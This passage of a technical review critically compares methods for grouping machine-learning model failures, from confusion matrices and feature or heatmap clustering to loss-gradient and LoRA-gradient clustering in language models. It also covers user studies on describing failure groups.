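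Each of the three slices therefore matches a single cell of a four-by-four table that an engineer could make in a minute. This is expected from the algebra, because Wang and colleagues took gradients from only the top two linear layers, and with four classes the residual mostly reflects which confusion occurred. They also clustered all 7,600 stories, so only nine of the 25 clusters had the required minimum of ten stories and accuracy of at most 10%. Clustering only the errors would have left more clusters to divide each confusion by subject.

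The idea that country names cause the "world" errors is untested. It came from reading the stories, and someone reading the stories in the same cell of a confusion matrix could have had it too. The test set has 1,900 business stories, and many of them probably name a country. If the model classifies nearly all of the ones that do correctly, country names can't be the whole explanation.

Splitting errors into finer groups is most useful when a task has few kinds of error. The catheter detector can only miss a catheter or report a false one, and a confusion matrix would count all the misses together. Henn and colleagues used gradient clustering to divide the misses into several groups, one of which matched a situation that clinicians already knew to be difficult.

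Wang and colleagues had less success with another two-class medical task, recognising COVID-19 in chest x-rays. Their fine-tuned network made 25 errors on 107 test images. They clustered the last-layer gradients of all the images into three groups. The network was 85% accurate on the largest. The second contained four false alarms and two correct answers, and the third contained six false alarms and one missed case. They concede that a layperson may not see how the groups differ, so they compared the patients' other diagnoses. Three of the six false alarms in the third group had SARS, and one of the four in the second had legionella. The network may plausibly confuse SARS with COVID-19, but differences of one to three patients could easily be due to chance.

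The objection about confusion matrices applies less to current language models. A model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so nobody can sort its errors into cells beforehand.

### Features and heatmaps

Attaoui and colleagues' study of 99 pipelines is the largest comparison of feature-based groups. It covers six networks for cars, with tasks such as tracking a driver's gaze or predicting a steering angle. Most of the failures were artificial, but the study also included errors on unaltered images for three of the networks.

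Some pipelines used heatmaps instead of features. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's output and works backwards, giving each unit a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. HUDD clusters these scores at whichever internal layer gives the tightest clusters. Like loss gradients, the scores come from a backward pass through the failing model. But they explain the prediction and don't use the correct label, so they can't show how the parameters would have to change. These are the results with UMAP and DBSCAN:

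| Representation | Artificial failures: purity | Artificial failures: causes covered | Natural failures: purity | Natural failures: causes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 features | 94.3% | 96.7% | 87% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 features | 94.9% | 93.3% | 87% | 95% |
| Inception-V3 features | 90.7% | 100% | 84% | 94% |
| HUDD heatmaps | 63.1% | 76.7% | 92% | 91% |
| LRP heatmaps, input layer | 60.4% | 65.0% | 86% | 70% |

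ResNet-50 produced slightly purer clusters on artificial failures, but Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16 because it worked better for rare causes. For causes that accounted for less than 18% of the failures, the VGG-16 clusters had an average purity of 94% and covered 85% of the causes.

The pretrained feature networks group images that look alike, which works very well when blur or darkness causes the failure. Heatmaps work badly for these causes. Blur changes every pixel, but a heatmap mostly shows which parts of the image determined the output, so two equally blurred faces can have quite different heatmaps.

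On natural failures, HUDD's heatmaps had the highest purity of all 99 pipelines. This suggests that information from inside the failing model matters more when the cause isn't a visible change to the whole image, but the evidence is weak. Attaoui and colleagues had to infer the natural causes from the settings of the simulator that produced the images. Many of these causes are angles close to the border between two classes, where errors often come from confusing one class with the other. Heatmaps start from the model's output, so they may recover such causes by reflecting which classes were confused, as a confusion matrix would.

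Purity can also be high without useful clustering. For the network that detects drowsiness, 279 of the 283 natural failures share one supposed cause, so putting them all in a single cluster would give a purity of 99%. Using one cluster for each of the three networks would give an average purity of about 55%. The paper's figures for the artificial failures are inconsistent. The HUDD pipeline has an average purity of 66% on these three networks in the detailed results but 99% in the summary, so it is unclear whether heatmaps did better on natural failures than on artificial ones.

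High purity also came with repetition. The VGG-16 pipeline returned 174 clusters for the 28 artificial causes it found, about six per cause. K-means on the same features, without UMAP, returned 19 clusters but found only 17 causes. Attaoui and colleagues think the repetition is acceptable because most clusters are small. They also cite their own earlier user study, in which people could identify the cause from five random images per cluster.

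### Clusters without a theme

A group can have low accuracy without having a theme that people can recognize. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) looked for topics on which a question-answering model fails, to teach people when to trust it. They averaged the model's last-layer vectors over all tokens and clustered 6,947 questions with k-means. The model did clearly worse than average on one cluster, but they could not find a theme in it.

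Mozannar and colleagues then clustered the questions with a separate sentence encoder. Again one cluster had low accuracy, and this time its questions had an obvious theme. They asked what two people or things have "in common". Clusters of the passages and answers showed nothing useful. An outside encoder groups texts by wording and subject, which people can easily recognise. The model's own features might reflect a real difficulty that has no simple description, or averaging over tokens might have removed whatever the questions shared. Retraining on part of the cluster could have helped decide between these explanations, but the researchers didn't try it.

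The researchers found only a few small weak areas in the real model, so they used a simulated one for their main user study. It was always right on some topics, such as politics, and always wrong on others, such as plants. Fifty people answered nine teaching questions, saw the correct answer and the model's answer after each, and wrote down what they had learned. Twenty-five identified the right topics, 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the form of the question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a comparison group, which saw examples chosen by another method and no description of the surrounding cluster, 14 of 50 identified the topics.

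People whose lessons were accurate later scored 63 on a measure of word overlap with the right answers, compared with 54 for the rest. The lessons may not have caused the difference, since careful people would probably do better at both tasks. Half the participants missed the pattern even though the simulated model failed on every question in a topic, which is more worrying because real failure groups are rarely that clear.

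### When the explanation is wrong

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people's explanations were correct. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five of those objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they made four groups with Domino, four with PlaneSpot and four by randomly picking photographs in which the model missed the object. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, 20 photographs at a time, and described where the model does worse.

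To check a description, the researchers collected up to 40 photographs that fitted it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a general sample of photographs of the same object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Groups from | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
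|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's groups were as easy to describe as Domino's, but about half of the descriptions were wrong. Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, only 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors. A group might include many photographs of pizza where the model missed the broccoli, but leave out the many where it found the broccoli.

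Participants also disagreed about how to describe the groups. Three people looked at each one, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. When researchers describe their own groups, as Wang and colleagues did, another reader might well describe them differently.

Domino uses CLIP embeddings and PlaneSpot uses the failing model's last layer, so Domino's higher score suggests that features from outside the failing model work better, as do Mozannar and colleagues' clusters. But PlaneSpot also compresses its features to two dimensions, so the choice of features may not explain its lower score. The check may also have favoured Domino, because the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that fitted each description. They apparently searched the same images that the groups came from,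 so some of the errors in Domino's groups could have been reused to test its descriptions.

Newer work offers better ways to check an explanation. SemSlicer, a tool from *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), searches for every example that fits a description, including those the model got right. Zhang scores how strongly each example fits an explanation and accepts the explanation only if errors become more common as the score rises. Either check would work on gradient-based groups, since it needs only a description and the model's results.

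In a newer user study, from *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners used two versions of a debugging tool on a model that classifies bears. All four preferred the newer version on every criterion. The study was small and did not check the participants' conclusions, so it provides little evidence about whether the tool helps anyone find the real cause.

None of these user studies tested groups made from loss gradients. The experiment by Johnson and colleagues would be a good template for a study that does. For each object, all the errors in that experiment were misses, so last-layer gradients would add almost no information to the features. If people described groups made from full gradients more accurately than groups made from features, the improvement would have to come from the earlier layers.

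## Gradient clusters in language models

Loss gradients are harder to use with language models than with classifiers. A classifier makes one prediction per input, which can be checked against a label, whereas a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many different answers can be acceptable. Outsiders also often can't access a language model's parameters. Several teams have clustered gradients from language models since 2025, but mostly to divide or thin out training data, so their results are indirect evidence about failures.

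### The loss of a written answer

A loss gradient requires a target. For a question x and a reference answer with tokens y_1 to y_T, the usual loss is

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

and its gradient is a sum of one gradient per token. Each token is a small classification problem with the whole vocabulary as its classes, so every token has a residual. But these classes are pieces of words, not meanings. "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" are the same answer and start with different tokens.

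The reference can also differ from the model's answer in ways unrelated to the error. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the reference is just "Canberra". The gradient then combines two changes, one towards the right city and one towards one-word answers. If every reference in a test set is one word long, errors with unrelated causes can have similar gradients because they share the change towards one-word answers.

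One remedy is to write a corrected version of the model's own answer and use the loss log p(wrong answer) − log p(corrected answer). Tokens before the first difference have the same probability in both texts, so their gradients cancel. In the example, only the gradients for "Sydney" and "Canberra" remain. Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar contrast between correct and incorrect sentences when tracing answers back to training data. For a long proof or program, though, someone has to find the mistake before writing the corrected version.

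In long answers, ordinary uncertainty about wording can also outweigh the mistake. Suppose a reference answer has 500 tokens, and the model gives the one crucial token a probability of 0.05 and every other token 0.9. The residual's entry for the right token is 0.95 in size at the crucial position and 0.1 at each of the others. If the feature vectors have equal lengths and point in unrelated directions, the 499 ordinary tokens together contribute a vector more than twice as long as the crucial token's. Averaging a feature embedding over all tokens dilutes the mistake even more, because the crucial token gets only 1/500 of the weight.

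### Gradients of LoRA adapters

Full gradients of models this large can take tens of gigabytes each, so most of these studies use the gradients of LoRA adapters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096. Together they have 262,144 entries, one sixty-fourth as many as W.

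If G is the gradient that W itself would have, then up to a constant factor

∇_B L = G Aᵀ and ∇_A L = Bᵀ G.

In a dense layer, G is the sum over tokens of the backpropagated signal b_t times the incoming activation a_t, so

∇_B L = Σ_t b_t (A a_t)ᵀ and ∇_A L = Σ_t (Bᵀ b_t) a_tᵀ.

The gradient for B keeps the whole signal but shortens each activation from 4,096 numbers to 32, while the gradient for A keeps the whole activation and shortens the signal. A LoRA gradient is therefore a compressed form of the full gradient, and the adapter determines which information remains.

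In the standard setup, B starts as all zeros and A as random numbers. The gradient for A is then zero, and the gradient for B contains only a random compression of the activations. This is a good reason to train the adapter a little before computing the gradients to be clustered. *GradientSpace*, a paper from Purdue University, first trains its adapter on 5% of the data.

Computing gradients only for small adapters, rather than for the whole model, saves a lot of storage. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) used rank-8 adapters with 2.2 million parameters on Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion. Each adapter gradient takes about 9 megabytes, so 5,000 take 44 gigabytes.

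### Experts trained on gradient clusters

*GradientSpace* reports a weak link between gradient similarity and text-embedding similarity, which is the starting point of the case for clustering gradients instead of embeddings. The Purdue team measured the link on 500 sentence pairs from a semantic similarity benchmark but gives no correlation coefficient. The sentences were not answers to anything, so the test can't show which measure groups errors better.

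Their main experiment tested whether gradient clusters are useful for training. They computed gradients for a small sample, reduced them to their main directions and ran k-means, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. To avoid storing every gradient, they then went through the full training set in batches, assigning each gradient to the cluster centre with the highest cosine similarity and moving each centre towards the average of the gradients recently assigned to it. They trained a separate adapter, called an expert, on each cluster, and a router that picks one expert for each new question.

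The table shows accuracy in percent. The mixed data set has 3,000 training examples each from finance, children's stories, programming and mathematics. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition problems. ELREA is an earlier method that also clusters gradients but combines the answers of several experts.

| Experts trained on | Llama-2-7B: mixed | Llama-2-7B: GSM8K | Llama-2-7B: MATH | Llama-3.2-1B: mixed | Llama-3.2-1B: GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B: MATH |
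|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, one adapter | 48.1 | 47.6 | 28.4 | 33.6 | 40.7 | 20.4 |
| Random clusters | 38.3 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.9 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Embedding clusters | 53.3 | 53.1 | 32.9 | 38.8 | 44.8 | 19.3 |
| Gradient clusters, ELREA | 56.2 | 52.4 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 22.2 |
| Gradient clusters, GradientSpace | 59.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 46.7 | 28.9 |

GradientSpace beat embedding clusters in all six comparisons, by 14 points on MATH with the larger model but by less than 2 on GSM8K with either model. ELREA, the other gradient method, did worse than embedding clusters on GSM8K with both models. Random clusters did much worse than a single adapter, so splitting the data itself lowers performance, and good clusters have to make up for that loss.

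The table's comparison between embeddings and gradients isn't fully controlled. The embedding baseline always used five clusters, whereas GradientSpace determined its own number and found seven in the mixed data. That probably doesn't explain the gap on MATH, where five clusters also worked best for GradientSpace. The team found it helpful to start GradientSpace's experts from the briefly trained adapter, but doesn't say whether the embedding experts started there too. The baseline also seems to have embedded only the question, whereas a gradient also depends on the worked solution, which can reveal the required technique much better. Embedding the question and solution together would have been a fairer control.

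The Purdue team attribute ELREA's lower scores to its use of random projection, but differences in how the methods use their experts seem a likelier cause. ELREA's projection shortens gradients to 8,192 numbers, which typically changes the cosine similarity between two gradients by only about 0.01.

The absolute scores are also puzzlingly high. *GradientSpace* lists 40.6% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH for Llama-2-7B without any fine-tuning. Meta, which made the model, reported 14.6% and 2.5%, even with worked examples in the prompt. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the scoring must have been unusual.

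### What the router's accuracy measures

The most informative result for the choice between features and gradients may be the router. It has to pick an expert before there is an answer, so it can't use the loss gradient that defined the clusters. The Purdue team compared four ways of choosing:

| Router | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 78.5% | 0.01 ms |
| Nearest average text embedding | 95.1% | 5.0 ms |
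| Nearest average gradient | 96.4% | 2,089 ms |
| Trained layer on a text encoder | 99.4% | 3.9 ms |

They don't define this accuracy or name the data they measured it on. It is most likely how often the router picked the cluster that the example's gradient fell in, since the router was trained with those clusters as labels. It can't be the share of questions answered correctly, because the best experts reached only 59.1% on the mixed data. It also doesn't show that the router chose the best expert for each question. Showing that would require running every expert on every question.

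On this reading, text features contain nearly all the information needed to recover the gradient clusters. The encoder is frozen, and only a linear layer on top of it learns from the cluster labels. With 768 features and seven clusters, which are typical for such an encoder and this data, the layer has about 5,400 parameters. That is too few to memorise arbitrary labels for 12,000 examples, so the result would be informative even if it were measured on the training data.

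This is compatible with the poor correlation across the 500 sentence pairs, because the router only has to tell a few broad groups apart, while the pairs test whether embeddings predict fine differences in gradient similarity. Several of those groups are easy to recognise from the text. Typical words in one were "stock", "tax" and "loan", and in another "mom", "Lily" and "once". Two others mixed programming with calculation, so the clusters don't simply match the four sources.

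Even a classifier that learns no weights and just picks the cluster with the nearest average embedding reached 95.1%, so the gradient clusters must also be fairly well separated in text-embedding space. K-means on embeddings can still miss them if other differences, such as subject matter, produce larger gaps. The gradients seem to have been useful for choosing where to divide the data, and an analyst could then sort new examples using features that take little compute. It is uncertain whether this would work on a list of errors, because errors from a single task have much more in common than children's stories and tax advice do, and a text encoder might not be able to separate them by cause.

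### Solutions from two teachers

A stricter test would hold the subject constant and vary only how the answer was produced. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) came close to this in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and computed the gradient of each solution's log-probability under a third model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They then randomly projected the gradients and clustered them. The clusters matched the two source models with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 98.7%.

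The problems came from one collection, so the clusters can't simply reflect different subjects. That is encouraging for failure analysis, where two errors on the same topic may have different causes. But Wu and colleagues don't report how well embeddings of the solutions would have done. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS probably differ in layout, phrasing and length, and word frequencies alone might separate them too. The score shows that gradients reflect a writer's habits, which can be a nuisance in error analysis. If two people wrote the reference answers for a test set, the gradients of the model's errors might split by author.

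They also clustered a mathematics data set with no known division and taught models to produce solutions in each cluster's style on request. Sampling equally from each style raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct by up to 10%. They compared this with ordinary training, not with random or embedding clusters. Even a random split had sometimes helped in an earlier experiment on number puzzles, so part of the gain may not come from the gradients.

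### A cheap substitute for the gradient

Some methods that claim to work in gradient space are closer to feature methods. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning*, reduce a training set by clustering it and keeping a balanced selection. For each text they compute

v = (1/T) Σ_t (p_t − 1) h_t,

where p_t is the probability of the right token and h_t is the last hidden state, and scale the result to length one. This takes one forward pass and no backpropagation. Selecting data for a 7-billion-parameter model took 0.19 hours, against 2.79 hours for a method that computes real gradients.

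The last-layer gradient of a text is Σ_t r_t h_tᵀ, with one row per token in the vocabulary. Position t contributes (p_t − 1) h_t to the row for the right token. Kim and colleagues add up these vectors regardless of which token they belong to, which discards the information about which word the model missed and which it preferred. The result is an average of the features that gives more weight to tokens to which the model gave low probability and less to those it got right with confidence, so it could still be useful for errors in long answers.

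Kim and colleagues checked the clusters against real gradients and found that pairs from the same cluster had more similar gradients than pairs from different clusters, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). They also read 400 programming examples and found that 82% matched the main type of task in their cluster, such as database queries or basic syntax. They named these types only after looking at the clusters, so a high figure is less surprising than if the categories had been fixed in advance. They set the number of clusters to the number of graphics processors, four in this case, which suits their purpose but wouldn't suit a search for causes. Comparing the method with a plain average of the hidden states would show how much the error weights contribute.

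### Splitting a gradient into several parts

K-means puts each example in one cluster, but a wrong answer can combine several problems. A model might misread a question and then also make an arithmetic slip. Rosser instead describes each training gradient as a sum of a few shared directions, called atoms. After shortening the gradients to 6,800 numbers, correcting them for curvature and scaling them to length one, the method looks for atoms d_j and coefficients α_ij that minimise

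Σ_i ( ½ ‖g_i − Σ_j α_ij d_j‖² + λ Σ_j |α_ij| ).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second makes most coefficients exactly zero, so each example uses only a few atoms. The user sets λ, which strongly affects how sparse the coefficients are. With 500 atoms and 5,000 training examples, λ = 0.1 gave a typical atom about 100 examples, or roughly ten atoms per example. At λ = 0.01 a typical atom covered half the data, and at λ = 1 every coefficient was zero.

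Rosser scored each atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original LoRA gradients of its 20 most strongly associated examples. Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the rest noise or overly broad mixtures. The five most coherent atoms scored between 0.61 and 0.73 and covered short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic, and classification into several categories.

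These atoms group examples by type of task rather than topic, so a history question and a science question can share an atom if both have a short factual answer. Rosser takes this as a sign that gradients reflect how the model computes an answer. But the form of the answer might explain much of the grouping. Two examples whose whole answer is "Yes" have the same target token, so their residuals tend to be similar whatever the questions are about. The coherent atoms mostly describe tasks with short or formulaic answers, as this explanation predicts. Applying the same decomposition to embeddings of the answers would help test it.

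An atom is also a direction in parameter space, so researchers can test it by changing the model's parameters along it, which a cluster of embeddings doesn't directly allow. When Rosser did this with an atom associated with bulleted lists, the share of answers with a bulleted list rose from 33% to 94%, and in the opposite direction it fell to zero. These are the best results from five step sizes in each direction, but the effect is large enough to show that the atom is connected to the behaviour and isn't just a pattern in the data. The atom's coherence was only 0.103, so anyone who had kept only the most coherent atoms would have missed it. An atom found among errors might similarly suggest how to fix them, but Rosser decomposed only training examples.

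Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, avoid the sum over a text by clustering single tokens. They follow a model through training and estimate how much its movement along one direction u in parameter space changed the loss on each token x. Between two saved versions of the model, the main part of this change is

(u · ∇L(x; θ_t)) (u · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)).

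The change in a token's loss along a direction u is estimated by multiplying the token's gradient along u by how far the parameters moved along u. Adding up these changes over training gives each token a curve for each direction, and the curves are clustered separately for each direction. Tokens whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction probably depend on the same skill.

The test model had 9 million parameters and learned to add three-digit numbers. The known skill was carrying a one from the previous digit. In the method's best cluster, 97.3% of the tokens required a carry, compared with 51.4% in the best cluster made from ordinary loss curves. The method clusters the tokens again for every direction, so it probably had more chances to produce one cluster made up almost entirely of carries. But following individual weights instead of chosen directions reached only 79.2%,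 which suggests that the choice of directions matters too.

The approach needs many saved versions of the model, and Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 40 million parameters. It also groups tokens by what the model learned rather than by what it still gets wrong. Errors that training never fixed may show no fall in loss to cluster.

### Gradients of corrections that a model failed to make

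Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) study failures more directly in *Confident but Wrong*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to correct machine translations from English into Sinhala. On 200 literary examples that all needed a correction, the model copied the translation unchanged in 71.5% of cases and matched the human correction in only 4%. GPT-5.2 sorted the corrections into four categories. Three Sinhala speakers checked 100 of its labels, and all three agreed with 73 of them.

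Wijesiri and colleagues averaged the LoRA gradients in each category and compared the averages. On the literary texts, the highest cosine similarity between two categories was 0.275, for style and accuracy. On a second data set, with much worse translations and more genuine errors, the highest was 0.051. They conclude that the model can't distinguish the types of correction on the literary texts, where translators made inconsistent changes, but that the types separate when the corrections are genuine.

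The lengths of the averages suggest a simpler explanation. If n gradients all have length s and are at right angles to each other, their average has length s/√n. Multiplying each average's length by √n should then give about the same number for every category.

| Category | Literary: examples | Literary: length of average | Literary: length × √n | Poor translations: examples | Poor translations: length of average | Poor translations: length × √n |
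|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58 | 1.58 | 12.0 | 32 | 2.68 | 15.2 |
| Fluency | 41 | 1.46 | 9.3 | 19 | 3.60 | 15.7 |
| Style | 82 | 1.21 | 11.0 | 119 | 1.53 | 16.7 |
| Retranslation | 17 | 2.04 | 8.4 | 29 | 2.97 | 16.0 |

On the poor translations, the products are nearly equal, so the differences in length are almost exactly what unrelated gradients would produce, provided individual gradients are about equally long in every category. Fluency has the fewest examples, which could explain its long average gradient, though Wijesiri and colleagues interpret that length as a clear training signal. Averages of unrelated gradients would also be nearly at right angles to each other, so the low cosines are weak evidence that the categories separate.

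Individual gradients for style corrections in the literary texts had lengths of roughly 8 to 10, but their average had a length of only 1.21, which implies a typical cosine of about 0.01 or less between two style corrections. People recognise style corrections as a category, but they hardly form a group in gradient space. The category could still contain smaller groups with similar gradients, but Wijesiri and colleagues didn't run a clustering algorithm, and they used only one trained model.

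The cosine of 0.275 between the style and accuracy gradients suggests that they share a component. Wijesiri and colleagues attribute the similarity to the model's tendency to copy, and a common push towards making any edit would produce it. Subtracting the overall average gradient before clustering, as Zeng and colleagues did within each class, might remove this component and leave the differences between errors.

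### Clustering descriptions of errors

Most methods for diagnosing language models work with text. *ProbeLLM* tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose parameters aren't public. It generates new questions, concentrates on areas where the model has failed before, and keeps only questions whose answers it can verify by running code or searching the web.

For each failure, GPT-5.2 compares the model's answer with the verified one and describes the error. An embedding model then turns the question and this description into one vector, and HDBSCAN clusters the vectors. The description is meant to keep failures from clustering by topic alone, so it plays the same role as the residual in a classifier's last layer. But here the relative weight of the question and the description depends on the embedding model, and the method doesn't require choosing a loss or computing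 a gradient.

In the last step, a language model names each cluster. It is given a few failures from the middle of the cluster and a few from the edge, with each edge failure paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Johnson and colleagues found that people who see only failures often describe a weakness too broadly, and the pairs address this by helping to show where the weakness ends.

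Across five tested models, the noise rate ranged from 32% to 51%. This is presumably the share of failures that HDBSCAN left outside every cluster. Fine-tuning on 150 to 200 of the discovered failures improved accuracy on error-prone questions without lowering it on ordinary benchmarks. This shows the failures are useful training data, but it doesn't test whether the groups are right, because the team, unlike Henn and colleagues, didn't repair one group at a time.

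A written description can also misidentify the cause of an error. GPT-5.2 is given the answer but not the computation behind it, so it may label two errors "miscounting" when one came from how the model splits words into tokens and the other from losing track of a long list. *ProbeAgent*, which clusters written explanations of agents' failures, relies on the same kind of judgment. Gradients depend on activity throughout the network, so they might separate the two errors, but the experiments described here don't test this.

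The data for such a test would be easy to collect. Several of the models in *ProbeLLM*, such as Llama 3.1 8B, have public parameters, and every failure comes with a verified answer. Someone could cluster the same failures once by their LoRA gradients and once by the embeddings of their descriptions, then fine-tune the model on part of each cluster. The verified answers would need a common format, or the gradient clusters might mostly reflect how the answers were written.
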